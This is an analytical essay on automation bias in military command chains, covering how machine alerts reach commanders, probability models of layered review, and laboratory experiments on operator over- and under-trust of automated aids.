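# Automation bias and machine alerts in military command chains: what intelligence failures show

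## How a machine alert reaches a commander, and four ways it can fail

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Armed forces have reason to worry about it because machines now do much of their surveillance. Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, radars track aircraft and help distinguish friendly from hostile ones, and newer software searches images and other sensor data for possible targets. When such a system finds something that needs human attention, it produces an alert, and people then decide whether to believe it, whom to tell and what to do.

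Staffs sometimes trust the machine too much, but they also dismiss correct alerts, and other correct alerts stall before reaching the commander who could have used them. Judging how well a military will use its machines therefore requires looking at the whole command chain, which is the people and offices between the source of an alert and the commander with authority to act.

### From sensor to commander

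The chain is easiest to follow in the American system for detecting missile launches, which two US senators examined after a run of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe infrared satellites that detect the heat of a burning missile motor. The system compares this heat with the signatures of earlier launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system raises an alert. A mistake in either direction is dangerous, because the system will miss a real launch if the threshold is too high and overwhelm its operators with alerts if it is too low. The senators called this balance a continuing problem, and it still is one. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile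 EW and NC3* (2026) summarises a US Strategic Command instruction that accepts possible false alarms in exchange for time when warning forces in a theatre of war.

The first person in the chain is an operator at a console, who can report a flash, hold it for a second look or dismiss it as harmless. Operators also help decide what the machine can detect. C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) describes a crew in Colorado that arranged its most accurate sensors to cover the region before the Iranian attack of January 2020. The crew could then only watch and wait, and no siren sounded when the attack began.

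The report goes from the console to people who see data from more than one sensor. According to Space Operations Command (2022), a US Space Force headquarters, it goes next to the Missile Warning Centers and the command centre of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command. Their staffs send "processed" information and threat assessments to the president, the defence secretary, Canadian leaders and the combatant commanders, who run US forces in a region or for a function. So by the time the president hears of a launch, somebody has merged the satellite's data with other data, judged the result and reworded it.

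In 1980 the duty officers of four command posts judged alerts in conferences. A missile display conference looked at the first indication. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. Between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Four matters went up to a threat assessment conference. Closing an alert was the normal and correct outcome, which is partly why a wrong closure is hard to notice.

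Alerts from software that searches images or intercepted signals may also pass through an analyst, who compares them with other reports and writes up what they mean together. Proctor (2024) observes in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, that most analytic units try to forecast the most likely outcome, whereas warning needs people who ask what is possible. An alert that points to something unlikely can therefore make it into the analyst's report but be mentioned only in passing. The US Department of Defense acknowledges this problem in *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), where it promises that a joint network will help minority opinions, which are "often discounted in standard analytic processes".

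At a headquarters, a watch officer receives the alert, or what remains of it, and checks a list to see who should be told. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper by trainers who observe American joint headquarters, reproduces tables showing which events the watch should report to whom outside the scheduled briefings, including the "wake-up criteria" for waking a commander. In one sample, the watch reports a major firefight to four officers and a minor one to a single officer, and informs the public affairs staff of both. Such lists are useful because a commander who hears everything gets absorbed in tactical detail and neglects the decisions that belong at that level.

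The filter can also drop significant events too early. The same trainers saw some operations centres take them off their lists before the staff had finished the follow-up. They also advise every headquarters to spell out whether an email counts as notification or only a phone call, who must receive it, and how soon, which suggests that some headquarters have not settled these rules.

The commander receives the alert last and can act, ask for more information or decide to wait. Subordinates can't tell whether a commander has decided to wait or hasn't read the alert unless the commander sends an acknowledgement, a recorded reply that confirms the alert arrived and states the decision.

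### Alerts and warnings

An alert comes from a machine, while a warning is a judgement by a person or a staff that a threat is coming, passed to someone who can act on it. Military usage blurs the two, since "missile warning" covers both the satellite's data and the general's assessment. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, an American text on the craft, treats warning as an assessment meant for the decision-maker. Proctor defines it more strictly, as an explicit communication to whoever has the responsibility and authority to act, meant to persuade that person and prompt a decision. It needs a sender, a message, a receiver and feedback, and the receiver has to understand that it is a warning. He thinks many would-be warnings fall short because an analyst puts the point on a slide or in a routine product and hopes the right person notices. The Department of Defense also includes the receiver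 in its definition, "a communication and acknowledgment of dangers".

Unless the commander is watching the display, as a ship's captain may be, someone has to turn the alert into a warning before it can prompt action. The warning then passes through the same watch desks, inboxes and briefings as one from a spy or a diplomat. Failures of purely human warning, such as those before Pearl Harbor in 1941, are therefore also evidence about how this shared part of the chain handles machine alerts. They provide little evidence about the first step, where an operator either believes the screen or doesn't, and they don't show what happens when a machine produces more alerts than any human source could.

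### Trusting too much and too little

Military decision-support systems go beyond detection. They analyse data and offer assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The American Maven Smart System, for example, uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) relays an estimate that twenty people using Maven performed about as well as an Iraq-war targeting cell with more than two thousand support staff. It adds that US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. If the estimate is even roughly right, the software removes most of the people who might have delayed a true alert or caught a false one.

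Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, a human operator confirmed an attack on an aircraft or other object the system had misidentified. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. For instance, the US Navy's AEGIS air-defence system can remove radar tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for clutter such as weather. If a real aircraft met those criteria, an operator who took the empty patch of screen for empty sky would be making an omission error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both kinds of error from aviation and monitoring tasks with older automation,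 and notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output when it deserves more trust than the alternative. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected this output. In the 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues say instead that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew never took in the information, the shootdown is not an example of algorithm aversion.

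A single bad outcome does not establish either fault. If a system is right ninety-nine times in a hundred and an operator follows it in the one case where it is wrong, the operator has made a commission error but has not necessarily shown bias. To identify bias, we need to know how good the machine was and how good the operator's own judgement would have been.

Over-trust has received more attention than aversion to the machine. Kahn and colleagues suggest this is because current AI tends to fail by producing plausible falsehoods, and because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results are equal. Diplomats have also emphasized over-trust. In the training provision of the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, they specifically ask states to mitigate automation bias. An operator with strong automation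 bias cannot also be averse to the machine, but an operator without the bias is not necessarily averse and may just be using the machine well.

### Four failures

Both faults concern a person facing a machine's output. A chain can fail without either of them, so it helps to sort cases by what happened to the alert:

1. Someone acts on a false alarm, an alert with no threat behind it.
2. Someone sees a true alert and dismisses it.
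3. A true alert never reaches anyone who can act on it.
4. The system raises no alert, and people take the silence for safety.

Acting on a false alarm is a commission error, and assuming there is no threat because no alert has sounded is an omission error. People may also dismiss a true alert for several reasons, including algorithm aversion and a long run of false alarms. A true alert can also be lost on its way up the chain of command, regardless of anyone's attitude to machines.

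Some failures are hard to classify. An alert that stops at a watch desk was dismissed if the officer judged it wrong or unimportant, and lost if the officer never read it, sent it to the wrong office or left it in a queue. The commander misses the alert either way, but the remedies differ, because training an officer to trust the machine more does not help with a message that nobody opened. The Vincennes case is also difficult. If the crew rejected the machine's output, as one account holds, they dismissed a correct indication that the aircraft was harmless, so the consequence looks like that of a false alarm.

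Responding to a false alarm is not always a failure. The damage comes from steps that can't be reversed. During the false alarms of June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater judged this prudent because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and the crews could switch the engines off again.

### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

A common answer to worries about military AI is to keep "a human in the loop", usually a person who must approve what the machine proposes. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) thinks the phrase gives a false sense of security, since adding a person does not by itself reduce the risk and sometimes increases it. For example, Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely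 than they would. Kahn notes that US policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which at least allows for the right amount to vary.

The phrase also leaves unclear which of the four failures the human is there to prevent. A person who must approve an attack can stop a false alarm, but only by checking it; the Patriot operators were in that position and confirmed. The power to veto also lets a person dismiss a true alert. An approver can't help when the machine raises no alert, because there is nothing to approve. Each extra person between sensor and commander also adds a point where an alert can stall.

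The information a person can see matters more than the person's mere presence. In the 1980 system, all four command posts received data directly from the satellites and one of the radars, along with NORAD's analysis of it. Before the June false alarms, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, was supposed to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer had to compare the direct data with NORAD's analysis first. An officer with both can catch a false alarm that arises in NORAD's equipment, and could in principle notice a launch that NORAD's analysis left out, but an officer with only the analysis can do neither.

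Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. They also asked, but did not answer, whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. A staff that is good at recognising false alarms may still be too slow to believe a real warning.

### What kinds of evidence there are

No one body of evidence covers all four failures. Probability theory shows what a given error rate implies for a chain of reviewers, but it cannot supply the rate. Laboratory experiments can measure error rates, but only for one person responding to one alert, in invented tasks with no lives at stake. Experiments with military people are closer to real conditions but scarce. Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, call the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI limited.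 The records of air-defence and missile-warning systems cover real operators under real stress, but only in a small number of incidents that investigators reconstructed afterwards.

Inquiries into surprise attacks are the richest source on warnings that staffs dismissed or lost. But they deal largely with human warnings, and because they start from attacks that succeeded, they leave out the many warnings that staffs were right to ignore. Reporting on the 2026 Iran war is the most relevant to current AI systems but also the least settled. Organisational studies help explain why people hold back bad news, though often in workplaces far from any war. Tests of reformed alarm procedures can show whether a change made a difference where it was tried, but the results may not apply to a command post.

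## What probability theory says about alerts and layers of review

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how a device or a person decides from noisy evidence whether something is there. The decision has four possible outcomes. If an attack is coming, a warning system can raise an alert (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). If no attack is coming, it can raise a false alarm or correctly stay silent. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to a weapon operator who must engage or abort, so a false alarm means engaging when no target is present.

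How often each outcome occurs depends on the detector's threshold and its sensitivity, meaning how well it tells attack days from quiet ones. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, represent the evidence on quiet days as one bell curve and the evidence on attack days as another, further along the same scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better sensors or better analysis, which move the curves further apart.

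In an invented example, an attack comes on 1 day in 1,000, and a system raises an alert on 95% of attack days and 2% of quiet days. These figures are generous because they give the system a d′ of about 3.7, whereas the detectors in Meyer and Kuchar's numerical examples mostly have a d′ between 0.5 and 2.

### How many alerts are true

Over 100,000 days there are 100 attacks, and the system raises an alert for 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1,998 of the 99,900 quiet days. Of 2,093 alerts, then, 95 are true, which is a precision of about 4.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

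precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

= (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045

Someone who expects a figure near 95% has committed the base-rate fallacy by confusing the chance of an alert given an attack with the chance of an attack given an alert, and leaving out the base rate. The alert is still informative. It raises the probability of an attack 45-fold, from 0.1% to 4.5%, while the absence of an alert lowers it to about 1 in 20,000.

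In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson worked through the same problem for software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. When the threat is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate. In the attack example, perfect detection would raise the share of true alerts only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 8.7%.

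Even a system that requires many indicators to agree before it raises an alert can produce more false alarms than its designers expect. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines software that tracks 1,000 indicators for each person, each with a 0.5% chance of an innocent match. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 1 in 10^35. But if the software flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. Staff who search a large body of data for "enough" suspicious signs are doing the second kind of search, but may quote the odds for the first.

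### When a response pays

Low precision doesn't settle whether to act. Let p be the probability that an alert is true. Responding to a false alert costs C, and responding to a true one averts a loss L, net of what the response itself costs. The expected gain from responding is pL and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so a response pays when pL > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + L).

Doctors have an equivalent rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits to Pauker and Kassirer. At a precision of 4.5%, there are about 21 false alerts for every true one, so responding is worthwhile when L is more than about 21 times C. If moving aircraft into shelters would prevent losses of fifty times its cost, a base should move them at every alert, although 21 of every 22 moves will be unnecessary. A long record of unnecessary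 responses therefore doesn't prove that a policy is bad.

C and L depend on the response, so one alert can justify a step with a low C but not one with a high C. Starting bomber engines, as crews did in June 1980, required much less confidence than launching a missile would have. Looking again is also an option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds, and the doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats above the upper one and tests further in between. A second look is worthwhile only if it can change the decision, and in missile warning it uses up minutes that commanders could not spare in a real attack.

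Whoever set the machine's threshold has already taken a view of these costs, perhaps without knowing it. In Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the system should raise an alert when the evidence is more likely on an attack day than on a quiet day by a factor of at least

((1 − base rate) / base rate) × C/L.

If the bell curves in the example are right, the weakest evidence that triggers an alert is only about twice as likely on an attack day as on a day without one. That alert threshold suits someone who thinks L is roughly 470 times C. A commander who puts L at ten times C would be right not to act on the alert alone. The designer and the commander could therefore disagree about whether the system works even if they agree on every probability.

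### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Few commanders see raw alerts. Suppose an alert must pass three reviewers in series to reach the commander. Each reviewer passes on 80% of true alerts and 30% of false ones, and their mistakes are independent. The 95 true alerts fall to 76 after the first reviewer, 61 after the second and 49 after the third. The 1,998 false alerts fall much faster, to 599, then 180, then 54.

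Precision rises to about 47%, and the commander may think well of a staff whose alerts are right nearly half the time. But 51 of every 100 attacks now come without an alert reaching the commander. The machine missed five of those, and reviewers stopped the alerts for the other 46. Each reviewer still looks competent, because each passes most true alerts and stops most false ones.

If any one of the three can forward an alert, alerts for about 94 in 100 attacks get through, but only about 7% of the forwarded alerts are for real attacks. Requiring any two to agree gives results between these and the results of requiring all three to agree.

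| Rule for reaching the commander | Attacks per 100 with an alert at the top | False alerts per 100,000 days | Precision | Response pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 21 × C |
| All three must pass it | 49 | 54 | 47% | 1.1 × C |
| Any two must pass it | 85 | 432 | 16% | 5.1 × C |
| Any one may pass it | 94 | 1,313 | 6.7% | 14 × C |

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied this trade-off in organisations that choose among projects. They called an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy if any one unit can approve it. A true alert corresponds to a good project, and bringing it to the commander corresponds to accepting it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison from two units to any number and added committees in which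 a set number of members must approve a project. If a committee of fixed size requires more members to approve, it accepts fewer bad projects but always rejects more good ones. They also proved that the best number of required approvals rises as the pool of projects gets worse.

There are 21 false alerts for each true one, which favours strict review, but a large L favours looser review. With the figures above, and a commander who responds to every alert that arrives, Sah and Stiglitz's condition makes unanimity the best of the four rules only while L is below about ten times C. Two of three is best from there to about 97 times C. Above that, any one reviewer should be able to forward an alert, and beyond about 900 times C the commander should see every alert. An armed force that fears a ruinous surprise attack but lets every desk veto an alert is using a stricter rule than its own estimate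 of L justifies.

The series of reviewers does badly even as a filter. If the assumed bell curves are accurate, the designer could have cut false alerts to the same 54 by raising the machine's threshold, and still caught about 67 attacks in 100, compared with 49 under the series of reviewers. The reviewers in the example have useful information of their own, but letting each one veto an alert wastes it.

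Reviewers in series can avoid much of this loss by being lenient. Reviewers of the same skill who pass 95% of true alerts would also pass about 61% of false ones. Three of them in series pass on alerts for 81 attacks in 100 at a precision of 15%, close to the result of the two-of-three rule. For this to work, each must remember that others will also check. Sah and Stiglitz mostly take individual error rates as fixed, though they acknowledge that people may adjust their judgements to offset colleagues' errors. A junior officer in a headquarters might do the opposite and hold back a doubtful alert to spare the general.

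Series review saves labour because each higher reviewer sees only what the desk below has passed. The three reviewers make about 3,000 checks per 100,000 days, whereas a committee whose three members all examine every alert would make more than 6,000. But Sah and Stiglitz note that if delay grows with the length of the sequence, a hierarchy is the slowest structure, a committee is the fastest, and a polyarchy falls between them. Mixed structures can achieve combinations of error rates that neither pure form allows, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), but they need more people to look at each case.

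The model also reduces every reviewer's opinion to a yes or a no. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) describes how this filters out most information on its way to the top of a hierarchy. Meyer and Kuchar's figures suggest how much a richer message might help. Two independent detectors with a d′ of 1 can reach a combined d′ of about 1.4 if they pool their full evidence, but only about 1.3 if one of them reports just yes or no. An officer who forwards "weak signal, one sensor, unlike last week's" gives the next reader more evidence than a bare alert would.

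How well this theory fits real organisations is uncertain. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Csaszar that tested Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on mutual funds. Fund managers make many similar decisions and soon learn the results, while a warning staff may never see a real attack.

### Reviewers who share a belief

Independence between reviewers' errors is the assumption most likely to fail in a command chain. Reviewers read the same intelligence summaries, attended the same schools and often look at the same sensor feed. *Recursive Organization Improvement*, a 2026 modelling paper on organisations of people and AI agents, represents this by having the agents on a task share, with some probability, one random draw that determines whether they err, and otherwise err independently. This leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged.

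If the three reviewers share a draw half the time, the series passes 62 attacks in 100, but it also passes 327 false alerts, and precision drops from 47% to 16%. The any-one rule passes 85 attacks in 100, down from 94. If the reviewers always share a draw, both arrangements perform exactly as a single reviewer would, passing 76 attacks in 100 at a precision of 11%, although the commander still hears that three people checked.

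The any-one rule performs worse if the shared error concerns only real attacks. If reviewers disagree at random about false alerts but share one theory of how the enemy would attack, they all reject a true alert that doesn't fit the theory. The rule then passes on alerts for 76 of every 100 attacks, along with all 1,313 false alerts, and precision is 5.5%, barely above the raw system's. Extra channels therefore help only if the reviewers in them can make different mistakes.

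Replacing some reviewers with software may not make their errors more independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model and then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated runs of one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 in the underlying judgements. Openly available models from different families still had correlations of about 0.6. Choosing the voting threshold according to how serious each kind of error is accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing for correlation accounted for the rest. None of the tasks involved military alerts, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a staff should not count three runs of the same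 model as three independent opinions.

Reviewers' judgements can also become dependent when they see each other's decisions. A reviewer may reasonably set aside private evidence and follow earlier decisions, and a wrong early judgement then spreads. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) finds that such cascades do not form if each person reports separately to the top manager without seeing colleagues' decisions. But the top manager must then read all the reports, which is the burden that layers of review exist to remove.

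### Unknown base rates and deliberate false alarms

The rate of 1 attack day in 1,000 was an assumption, and no staff can determine the true rate from its records. If attacks come on 1 day in 100, the same system has a precision of 32%, and a response is justified once L is twice C. At 1 day in 10,000, precision is about 0.5% and L must exceed 210 times C. Twenty years without an attack would nearly rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 but would be unsurprising at either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the L needed to justify a response is about ten times as large at the lower of those two rates.

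The base rate also changes from week to week. If other intelligence puts the chance of an attack tomorrow at 1 in 20, an alert from the same machine is 71% likely to be true. A watch officer may have learned, correctly, that such alerts are usually false in quiet years, but that lesson no longer applies. In many headquarters, the people who judge enemy intentions work in a different office from the people at the consoles, so they need to tell them when that judgement changes.

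Responses can also distort the record of which alerts were true. Djulbegovic and colleagues caution that the medical rule assumes the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. A military response can break a similar assumption by changing the probability of an attack. If a mobilisation deters an attack, the staff will log the alert as false and underestimate the alerts' precision. If the mobilisation provokes an attack, the alert will look true.

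An adversary can exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites security lore from 1948 that an intruder should approach an ordinary alarm system during normal working hours, when guards who are used to false alarms will be lax. A state can go further and produce the false alarms itself, with exercises or feints that look like preparations for war. If it raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% of quiet days, precision falls below 1% and the break-even point rises from 21 to 105 times C. A staff that puts L at fifty times C and follows the rule mechanically will then switch from answering every alert to answering none, which is when the adversary would want to attack. Past precision is a poor guide when an enemy has been manipulating it, so the staff needs some evidence that is hard to fake, such as supply movements that an exercise wouldn't require.

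### When ignoring an alert is a bias

An officer who does not act on an alert may still have used it properly. Suppose L is ten times C. After an alert, the odds are about 21 to 1 against an attack, so the officer should act only if other, independent evidence is at least 2.1 times as likely on an attack day as on a quiet one. Without an alert, the officer should act only if that evidence is at least about 1,960 times as likely on an attack day. The alert should therefore reduce the strength of further evidence the officer requires by a factor of 931.

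That factor depends only on the system's hit and false-alarm rates. Meyer and Kuchar point out that it does not depend on the costs or the operator's own skill, and the base rate also cancels out, so it can be used to test for bias even when nobody can say how likely an attack is. An officer who demands the same evidence whether or not an alert has sounded is underusing the machine, even if few of its alerts are true. An officer whose demand for evidence changes by much more than the right factor is relying on the machine too heavily, which is automation bias. Counting the alerts an officer dismisses does not detect either error.

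Both faults can make the combination of person and machine worse than one of them alone. In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, a person with a d′ of 1 and a machine with a d′ of 2 together reach at best about 2.06. The person's judgement can therefore improve detection very little, and detection can get a good deal worse if the person overrules the machine too often. With a poor machine, the person may do worse by deferring to it. These calculations cover only detection, and a person may be there for other reasons, such as deciding how to respond.

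If a system's alerts have a precision of 4.5%, the chance that twenty in a row are all false is about 39%. A staff that already knew the system's error rates therefore learns almost nothing from such a run and should treat the twenty-first alert like the first, even though the cry-wolf effect may make it less attentive. But a staff that had been told the system was right half the time has good reason to stop believing that, because the chance of such a run would then be about one in a million.

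## Laboratory experiments on how operators treat alerts

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which alerts will be false and which events the machine will miss, then record how people respond. Most of what armed forces believe about automation bias comes from such experiments in the 1980s and 1990s. Many of them simulated flying, because airlines were then automating their cockpits.

### When the machine stays silent

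*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop checking a machine that seems to be working. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

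Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave more detailed figures in an earlier report on the same kind of experiment, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Their 24 participants faced sixteen malfunctions every ten minutes. A "high" automated system caught fourteen of them (87.5%) and a "low" one caught nine (56%). Participants whose system alternated between these levels were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with a constant system stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, the constant-system group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

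Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer: people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and similar encounters later confirm that view. If the machine's performance keeps changing, people have a reason to keep checking it.

Military writers often draw a different lesson from this literature, that more accurate machines make their users more careless. Kahn and colleagues base it on a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with constantly accurate automation than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. But that comparison changes both accuracy and constancy. In the 1992 experiment, constancy mattered but accuracy apparently didn't. People whose system constantly caught 56% of malfunctions did no better than people whose system constantly caught 87.5%, which the researchers called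 somewhat surprising. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real effect of accuracy, and neither system was nearly as reliable as a military buyer would demand.

Research on visual search provides better evidence that rare failures are easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed about 7% of them when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As a machine improves, its errors become rare targets too. An operator who has checked a feed a thousand times and found nothing correctly expects that the next check will probably find nothing, and so looks less carefully or gives up sooner.

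Competing work also affects how well operators monitor automation. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants caught the system's misses very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency appeared only when they also had to steer and manage fuel, and in the 1992 version the researchers had told them to focus on those other tasks. Some of the neglect therefore came from following that instruction, although everyone received it and only one group did badly. A watch officer with a telephone, several chat windows and a briefing to prepare also has to monitor alerts alongside other work.

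### Following a wrong alert

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment that researchers cite most often for both kinds of error. Skitka also describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the hundred events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

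This design avoids the usual difficulty in identifying automation bias because the other evidence was perfect and on the same screen. Anyone who looked at that evidence had no reason to follow the aid when the two disagreed.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average in her results implies 59%.) The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly half followed five or six of the six, and only one student followed none.

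Yet the group with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 against 84. It gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those twelve events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. Failing to notice an attack does far more harm than that, so a military that judges an aid only by its average accuracy in trials could choose one that makes the worst outcome more likely.

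The aided group steered no better than the other group, even though steering needed their eyes all the time. This weakens the defence that the students didn't check the aid because checking would have taken attention away from steering.

On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct notice 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But differences in the students' attitudes did correlate with their errors. Students who felt that they could hand responsibility to the aid followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who believed it made them more accurate (0.59). Those who thought it gave bad instructions more often followed fewer of them (−0.44). Skitka's summary reverses this last result, as if people who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the questionnaire asked how often the aid failed. The students answered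 all these questions after the flights, so we can't tell from the correlations whether the attitudes produced the errors.

The conditions were far from those of a command post. The students took part for course credit, nobody could get hurt, and the experiment took a little over an hour of flying. The aid failed about once every five or six minutes, while a missile-warning crew may go years without a failure that matters. If the results on rare targets carry over, that should make the failure harder to spot, though the crew will have had far more training and has far more reason to care.

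### Pilots, partners and accountability

Skilled professionals are also prone to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots used to computerised cockpits on flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave misleading information, and the pilots made both omission and commission errors. When explaining their decisions afterwards, some also described cues that had never appeared. They expected certain indications to accompany the event that the automation had announced, and remembered seeing them. An operator who tells an investigator that the other instruments agreed with an alert may therefore be sincere but wrong.

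Later laboratory experiments have distinguished several ways people follow a wrong alert. Some people don't check all the available information. Others check it, see that it contradicts the machine, and side with the machine anyway. A third group looks at the contradictory information but doesn't register it. An order to check the raw data helps the first group but does little for the third, who already look at the data.

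Skitka found that adding a second person made no significant difference to how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce or followed its wrong instructions. The experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a shorter version of the same task. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all conditions, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions.

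If two people each miss 31% of events independently, a pair should miss only about 10%. With 48 crews on each side, the experiment would probably have detected a gap that large, although it might not have detected a modest benefit. The partners were watching the same display with the same aid, and each could assume that the other was checking, so their errors probably overlapped. A parallel NASA study of two-person crews of real pilots also found automation bias, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

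The same experiment tested three kinds of training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce commission errors compared with telling them that they *could*. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect either. Only explaining automation bias itself, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, helped. Students who received this explanation followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as the other students, perhaps because, without an instruction on the screen, nothing prompted them to be suspicious.

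Evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Imposing accountability made no significant difference with the airline pilots, possibly because telling pilots they are responsible for an aircraft adds little to what they already believe. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, doubts that these older findings apply directly to today's systems.

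### Crying wolf

Shlomo Breznitz studied the opposite of overtrust, people's weaker response to a warning after a false alarm, and gave it its popular name in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then threatened them again. They reacted less strongly to the second threat. He mostly measured fear, including changes in heart rate, so his work shows that people fear a warning less after a false alarm, but not that they would fail to act on it.

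In experiments published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured how people responded to alarms of varying reliability that interrupted a demanding task. About nine in ten matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true and to three-quarters when three-quarters were true. Most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or almost none.

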